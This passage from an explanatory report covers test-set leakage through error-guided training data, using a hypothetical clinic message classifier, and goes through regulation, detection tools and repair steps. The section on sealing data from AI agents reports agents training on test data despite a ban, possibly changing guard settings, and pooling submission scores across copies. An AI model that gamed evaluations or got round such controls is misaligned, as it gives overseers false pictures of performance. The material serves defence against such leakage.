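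- The "predict" and "explain" operations have no such guard. A developer can get predictions for every test row, compare them with the labels and work out the errors or the score by hand.
- The record lasts for one session. Restarting the program clears it.
- A developer can split the same data again with a different random seed. The new test set has a new fingerprint, so the software treats it as unused. If each test set holds 20% of the data, about 80% of the new one comes from examples that were available for development the first time.
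- Some kinds of column prevent the software from taking a fingerprint at all, and it gives no warning.
- Developers can create a leaky column before splitting the data, or turn the guards off with a single setting.

The design is also awkward to use with error-guided data. The "fit" operation accepts only data that "split" has registered. If a developer adds 300 new messages to the training set, its fingerprint should no longer match, and the software should reject it. The obvious workarounds are to turn off the guards or to split all the data again, but splitting again would mix synthetic messages into the test set. To support error-guided data, the software would need a way to add training examples without changing the test set.

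The rule can also be too strict. The redesigned ticket experiment scores 30 frozen classifiers in one batch, but this rule would block scoring after the first classifier. The team would need a single operation that scores the whole batch.

No study has tested whether people who use the software make fewer mistakes. Roth, who develops and distributes it, calls this the central open question and suggests a classroom experiment with about 25 students per group.

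### Sealing data from AI agents

Controlling access to test labels matters more when AI agents build the models, because agents can read any file their account can open and can run hundreds of trials overnight. Telling agents not to use the test set isn't enough. Rank and colleagues found that some agents trained on test data despite an explicit ban.

Agents may also leak test information without breaking any instruction. Roth argues that language models tend to write code that picks the model with the best test score, because so many of the programs they learned from do this. A guard inside the agent's code would catch some of these mistakes, but the agent may be able to change the guard's setting, and the guard's record starts empty in each new session.

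The scorer therefore has to run outside the agent's workspace, on an account or machine that the agent can't reach. The agent submits a model, and the scorer runs it without network access and returns only the agreed total. The agent shouldn't see detailed logs or error messages, since these often quote the example that caused a problem. It shouldn't receive the test inputs either. A capable language model can label a patient's message as well as many people can, so the agent may be able to work out most of the labels from the inputs alone.

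Repeated scoring is a larger problem with agents because they can submit so quickly. An agent that submits a version every six minutes gets 100 scores in ten hours, as many as the random-guess attack used to reach 57% on 1,000 examples. An agent trying to improve a real classifier would probably inflate its score much less, but it may take less than an hour to use up a submission limit that seemed generous for a person.

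The submission limit should apply to the whole project, not to each agent or session. Ten copies of an agent with ten submissions each can pool 100 scores through a shared notes file, just as a contestant can pool scores from ten accounts. The scorer has to count the submissions, because an agent that starts afresh has no record of earlier ones.

An agent can still study errors under these restrictions, because it can have full access to the training and inspection sets. The external scorer gives it a limited number of results from the score-only set. A person can then run the sealed test after the agent has finished and can no longer change the model.

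### What regulators require

In 2022, the FDA recommended that companies test detection software on data that are independent of the development data and "sequestered" from them. Companies should define the correct answers, the scoring method and the main measures before collecting the test results. They may add cases that are hard for doctors, such as small polyps, but shouldn't choose cases based on how the software performed on them.

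A company that reuses test cases should report results separately for the reused cases and the ones it has never used. If the software does much better on the reused cases, the company may have tuned it to them. Splitting the cases into smaller groups makes each result less precise, but the FDA still considers the direction of the difference useful.

These recommendations aren't binding, so companies can propose another approach if it satisfies the law. They also cover only a narrow group of products and don't apply to software that sorts patients by urgency, such as the clinic's classifier.

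The FDA's January 2025 draft of *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* covers AI-enabled medical devices in general. It explains that FDA reviewers need to know whether the test data are independent of the training data, for example because they come from completely different clinical sites. Reviewers also need to know whether the company kept the test data away from the model's developers and the development stage. This second point comes closer to what error-guided data requires than a ban on shared records would, because it covers what the developers know.

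The draft isn't in force. The FDA has put the final version on its B-list, the lower of two priority levels for planned guidance. AI is still among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027, as Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

The EU AI Act is binding law but is much less specific about test data. It defines testing data as data used for an "independent evaluation" that confirms a system's expected performance before release. It separately defines validation data as data used to evaluate and tune a trained system, which may be part of the training set. Under these definitions, a test set that developers use to decide what training data to write looks more like validation data.

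The Act's detailed data rules apply to high-risk systems. Article 10 requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete. Article 9 requires developers to test against measures and thresholds defined in advance. The technical documentation must describe the testing data and include test logs and reports, dated and signed by the people responsible.

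These provisions don't require a separate custodian, limit the number of times a developer can use a test set, or forbid developers from reading individual test errors. A company could argue that its evaluation was independent because no test example was in the training set. Standards bodies or courts may settle whether that is enough to make an evaluation independent.

The clinic may need to know the answer because the EU AI Act lists emergency healthcare patient triage systems as high-risk, and that category could include a classifier that decides which messages are urgent. Most high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed postponing them in November 2025, so developers should check which date applies to their system.

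## Finding out whether a leak has happened, and repairing the result

Access rules protect a test set only after a team adopts them. Someone who reviews or takes over a finished project often finds a good test score but no record of where the training data came from. They then have to work out whether test labels influenced that data and, if so, what to do about it.

### Start with the records

The history of the training data is the most useful evidence. For every example added after the first test score, the reviewer should look for its seed, the errors that prompted it and the date. The clinic's records might look like this, in a project where the developer first opened the list of test errors on 10 March:

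| Added training data | Seeds | Errors that prompted it | Date | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 messages about medication | Training set | Inspection set | 3 March | No leak |
| 300 apologetic messages | None | Test set | 12 March | Leak, if the same test set supplied the final score |
| 80 messages about children | Unknown | "Team discussion" | 20 March | Can't tell |

The date alone clears the medication messages, because the developer wrote them before anyone had seen a test error. The messages about children may be harmless, but the reviewer should record that the evidence is missing instead of guessing. *Beyond the Text* (2026) set out to audit 188 code repositories produced by AI research agents and classed 92 of them as "unverifiable", not inconsistent, because they contained too little evidence.

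The next step is to count how many times anyone scored a model on the test set, including abandoned runs. Scoring logs, saved prediction files and old versions of the code can help with this. If the count is 20, picking the best version could have raised the reported score by about 2.4 points on a test set of 1,000 examples, even if nobody looked at the examples the model got wrong.

In an automated project, the reviewer also needs to know which scores the program used to make its choices. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two AI systems that run whole research projects. Neither system used the test data during training, but both had access to test scores when choosing which experiments to report, and favoured experiments that did well on them.

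Faults such as leakage are much harder for reviewers to detect when they have only the finished paper. Luo and colleagues had a language model judge whether AI-generated research contained faults such as leakage or selective reporting. It was right 51% of the time when it had only the paper, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

Checking a report's numbers against the logs won't expose a leak, because a leaked score is a genuine output, like the 85% that the clinic's script printed. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, tested an automatic check like this on scientific results. The check flagged all 49 cases where the report, the results file and the log disagreed, but none of the 25 where all three contained the same wrong result. An AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25. The auditor did much worse on ordinary code, where eight readings flagged 30% of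 the faulty programs and 16% of the correct ones. Dong didn't test it on error-guided data, so reviewers should treat an AI auditor's findings as leads to follow up.

### Warning signs in a report

Even without records, a written report may contain signs of a leak:

- Plots or tables of individual errors come from the test data, as iGAiVA's red dots did.
- There is no third data set. A team with only training and test data probably used the test data to choose between versions.
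- The gains are concentrated on examples that someone inspected. New data should help the class they target, so a gain in that class isn't suspicious by itself. It becomes suspicious if it doesn't extend to other examples from the same class.
- The team describes its new data as a response to the model's failures, but doesn't give the source of those failures.
- Two versions of a model have scores on the same test set, and the team changed the training data in between.

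None of these proves that a leak happened, and some are very common. Ghamizi and colleagues consider it ideal to create new data from the training set and keep the test set for evaluation, but they did not find this in any of the nine retraining papers they reviewed.

### The split-half check

A team that wants to read test errors can measure how much this inflates the score if it leaves half the test set unread. Suppose there are 1,000 test examples. Before anyone looks at them, a script picks 500 at random, and the developers may read only those. The model makes 100 errors in each half. The developers read the 100 they are allowed to see, write new training data and retrain the model.

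| | Inspected half | Uninspected half |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before retraining | 100 | 100 |
| Old errors fixed | 60 | 15 |
| New errors | 5 | 5 |
| Errors after retraining | 45 | 90 |
| Accuracy before | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy after | 91% | 82% |

The 82% figure is the more trustworthy one because the examples it was measured on had no influence on the new data. Its standard error is √(0.82 × 0.18/500), or 1.7 points, so a 95% interval runs from about 79% to 85%. Pooling the two halves would give 86.5%, which is more precise but too high.

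The 2-point gain is less uncertain than the score, because only 20 answers changed in the uninspected half, 15 for the better and 5 for the worse. The interval for the gain runs from about 0.3 to 3.7 points, and two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about once in 24 tries, so the new data probably helped a little.

The evidence that reading the errors inflated the score is much stronger. The gains in the two halves differ by 9 points, with a standard error of about 1.8. The model fixed 15 errors in the uninspected half for every 60 it fixed in the inspected half, so c, the share of fresh errors that resemble the inspected ones, is about 0.25. It may be lower, since any retraining would probably have fixed a few of the 15.

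The team has to set up this check before anyone reads the errors, because once a developer has read all 200, none are left unread for comparison. The 800 examples the model got right can't take their place, because a new model can't score higher on those. Splitting the test set at random afterwards would mislead the team. Both halves would contain errors the developer had read, so both would show a similar inflated gain, and the project would appear clean.

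A partial reading doesn't help either if the developer chose which cases to read. People tend to start with short or obvious cases, so the unread ones would be harder and the gap between the two groups would exaggerate the leak. Messages from one patient should also stay in the same half, for the same reason that they should stay in the same data set.

Luo and colleagues used another check that has to be set up in advance. In one version, they flipped 20% of the labels in the validation and test sets of a two-class task and left the training labels alone. A model that has learned the true rule perfectly should score about 80%. A score well above that means some of the flipped labels reached the model.

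This works best for models that are nearly perfect. A classifier with a true accuracy of 80% would score about 68% on those labels (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so a leak could add 12 points before the score reached the ceiling. A developer at the clinic who read the errors would also soon notice that many labels were absurd.

### What detection tools find and miss

Developers can check for related faults with duplicate searches, permutation tests and code analysis. None of these methods is designed to detect error-guided training data, so a clean result is weaker evidence that no such leak has happened than it may seem.

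A **near-duplicate search** compares each training example with each test example and lists the pairs whose similarity exceeds a threshold. The results depend heavily on that threshold and on how the search represents the examples. *bioLeak* (Korkmaz, 2026) describes an R package for auditing biomedical models and tries it on gene-activity data from 2,015 samples in 14 ovarian cancer studies. Even with a careful split that held out one study at a time, the search returned 21,435 pairs of nearly identical samples. Some may be repeat measurements or the same patient in two studies, but there are too many pairs to check by hand.

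Such a search often misses reworded copies and error-guided examples, so a reviewer may learn more by comparing the new training messages with the old model's errors on the test set and on a second, unread held-out set. If the messages are much closer to the test errors, those errors probably guided them. However, a project under suspicion often lacks a second held-out set.

When outsiders can't read a language model's training data, researchers have to infer from the model's behaviour whether it trained on a benchmark item. *Keep Evaluation Fair* (Keung and Yu, 2026) does this using features of the code a model generates. Its method beat eight earlier ones in most comparisons on eight programming benchmarks. But it tests whether benchmark items were in the training data, so it isn't designed to detect new tasks that someone wrote after studying the model's failures.

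The quick permutation test in Korkmaz's package shuffles the test labels many times and checks whether the model's predictions fit the real labels better than the shuffled ones. It detects any predictive skill, legitimate or not. In simulations with 250 examples and no real pattern to learn, the test caught three kinds of leak in every run and raised a false alarm in 9% of clean runs. When there was a real pattern, it flagged 82% of clean runs. The clinic's classifier is clearly better than chance, so the test would flag it with or without a leak.

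*PRAISE* (Achterweust, Groot Nibbelink and colleagues, 2026), a guide to running published AI models for scientists who don't program, recommends a different version. The team shuffles the training labels and retrains the model, whose score should then fall to chance. If it doesn't, something is wrong with the pipeline, such as a script that also trains on the test set with its true labels. This test would miss a leak through error-guided data. With their labels shuffled, the 300 apologetic messages would teach the classifier nothing useful, so its score would fall to chance as it would in a clean project.

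*Data Leakage in Notebooks* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2022) presents a static analysis program, which reads code without running it. The program traces each data set in a notebook (a file that combines code with its results) from loading to training and scoring. Developers use the same commands to score validation and test data, so the program treats data scored repeatedly as validation data. It warns that an independent test is missing if no model in the notebook has a score on data used only once.

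The researchers checked the tool against 100 notebooks they had labelled by hand. Of its 41 warnings, 40 were correct, but it missed 19 of the 59 faults. It also flagged almost 30% of more than 100,000 public notebooks.

The program analyzes only the current version of the code. If a developer edits one line and reruns the scoring 20 times, the notebook may contain a single scoring command. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the program can't detect when several notebooks share a test set. Such a program would also treat the clinic's 300 new messages like any other data file.

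Later tools are easier to use but don't solve this problem. In *LeakageDetector 2.0*, Truong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put the same analysis into a popular code editor and added automatic fixes, but they didn't measure the analysis's accuracy again. The fix for a reused test set inserts a command to load new test data, which the developer still has to collect. Developers should also check the fixes, because the repaired code in the paper's printed example prepares the new test data but then scores the model on the unprepared version.

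*scicode-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) uses a small language model instead of fixed rules to detect leakage. On notebooks that Yang's team had labelled, it detected every case of preprocessing before the split, although about a third of its warnings for that problem were wrong. It detected only 18% of the cases of repeated scoring, and none of the cases where training and test data overlapped.

No tool can examine what a developer remembers, or detect that they made a request to the nurses because they had read a test message. Korkmaz's warning that the R package "does not prove the absence of leakage" matters most in this case.

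The reviewer therefore has to ask people, preferably while they still remember. A good first question is what each person was looking at when they decided this kind of data was missing. The reviewer should ask the nurses and annotators as well as the developers. Most people will answer honestly if the question doesn't sound like an accusation, since few of them will think they did anything wrong.

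### A suspected leak that wasn't one

Reviewers can also see leaks that aren't there. Three chemistry students and their tutor followed the PRAISE guide to reproduce ProSmith, a published model that predicts which enzymes act on which molecules. They suspected a leak because their leakage checklist flagged the program's use of validation data in training. They reported this to ProSmith's developer, and someone then inspected the code.

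The code used the validation data to decide how much weight to give each of several component models. It then retrained those models on the training and validation data together and scored the result once on the test set. This is common practice, and it doesn't bias the test score, because no decision uses the test data. The alarm was probably due in part to the wording of the checklist, which permits validation data only for choosing settings and deciding when to stop training.

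The students changed the program anyway, so that they would validate and test exactly the same models. Accuracy on the test set fell from 92% to 90%, and the Matthews correlation (a score where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) fell from 0.80 to 0.74. Achterweust and colleagues attributed the fall to the smaller training set and noted that it was within the usual variation between runs, though closing a leak would also be expected to lower the scores.

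The explanation is plausible, but they trained each version only once and didn't test it. They could have put the validation data back and removed the same number of examples at random from the combined set. If the score had stayed low, the amount of training data would explain the fall.

Korkmaz's cancer example also shows why a reviewer should change one thing at a time. The careful analysis had an AUC of 0.610 and the deliberately leaky one had 0.810. But 0.072 of that 0.200 gap came from dropping a rigid gene-selection rule, a change unrelated to leakage. A reviewer who compared only those two analyses would have attributed the whole gap to leakage.

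### Repairing the result

If a leak did happen, deleting the 300 messages and retraining won't make the test set usable again, because the developer still remembers the errors. The team needs new test data, and the order of the steps matters:

1. **Reclassify the exposed test set as validation data.** This applies to the whole set, including examples nobody opened, since a list of errors also reveals which predictions were right. The only exception is a random half that the team kept unread from the start.

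2. **Freeze the model.** The team should freeze the baseline as well, along with the code that prepares the data for each. Otherwise someone may make one last improvement after seeing the new messages.

3. **Obtain a fresh test set from the same source.** The people who label it should follow the original rules and shouldn't see either model's predictions. When one organisation builds a model for another, Yang and colleagues suggest that an outside evaluator hold the test data. They acknowledge that this can be expensive, because the evaluator has to understand the data well enough to split it properly, and may even have to collect it.

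4. **Run the baseline on the fresh test set too.** New examples may be harder or easier than the old ones. Suppose the clinic's original classifier scores 77% on 1,500 fresh messages, down from 80%, and the retrained one scores 79%, down from 85%. Someone who compared the new 79% with the old 80% would conclude that the 300 messages did harm, when they actually added 2 points.

5. **Correct the published claims.** The old score may appear in a paper, a product page, a contract and a grant report. Each correction should give the new figure beside the old one and name any conclusion that no longer holds.

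### If there are no fresh data

The clinic receives new messages every day, and a nurse can label them. A team studying a rare disease or a survey that ended years ago may have no more data to label.

It can still report the original classifier's 80% if this was the first score and nobody had yet used the test set to make decisions. It can also report the 85% as a validation score on the messages that guided the new training data, and describe which errors the retrained classifier fixed and which it introduced.

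Scores on the exposed test set can't establish that the classifier will be 5 points better on new patients, or that it is 2 points better than a rival. Data from another clinic would provide an uncontaminated test, but it would measure how well the classifier works somewhere else.

### What to disclose

A disclosure doesn't need to be long. Using the hypothetical results above, and assuming that exactly one classifier was right on 150 of the 1,500 fresh messages, the clinic could write:

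> The original classifier scored 80% on 1,000 test messages. The developer then read its 200 errors and wrote 300 training messages in response. The retrained classifier scored 85% on the same 1,000 messages, which we now treat as validation data. The team scored no other models on them. We froze both classifiers and scored each once on 1,500 newly collected messages, labelled by nurses who saw no predictions. The original scored 77% and the retrained classifier 79%, a gain of 2 points (95% interval 0.4 to 3.6).

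Two existing forms cover some of the same points. REFORMS is a reporting checklist for research that uses machine learning. In model info sheets, researchers explain why their results don't suffer from known kinds of leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan, who keep the survey of affected papers, helped develop both.

Achterweust and colleagues condensed leakage items from this work into four checks. A team must split the data before processing them, keep identical or closely related records in the same set, use the test set only once, for the final score, and record how it made the split so that others can repeat it.

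The clinic's original project could pass every check except the one on using the test set once, and even for that check a developer might sincerely answer that they had used the test set only for scoring. None of the four checks covers who read individual test errors or what that person changed afterwards. The clinic's statement includes both facts, and a team can add the same information to whatever form a journal requires.

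There is little evidence on how much such forms help. Roth argues that checklists such as REFORMS did not stop leaked results from reaching reviews of whole fields, citing a 2025 study of brain-imaging research. According to Samsonau, that study found procedures consistent with leakage in 45% of the MRI studies in one meta-analysis. But most of those studies were probably finished before their researchers could have used REFORMS, which dates from 2024.
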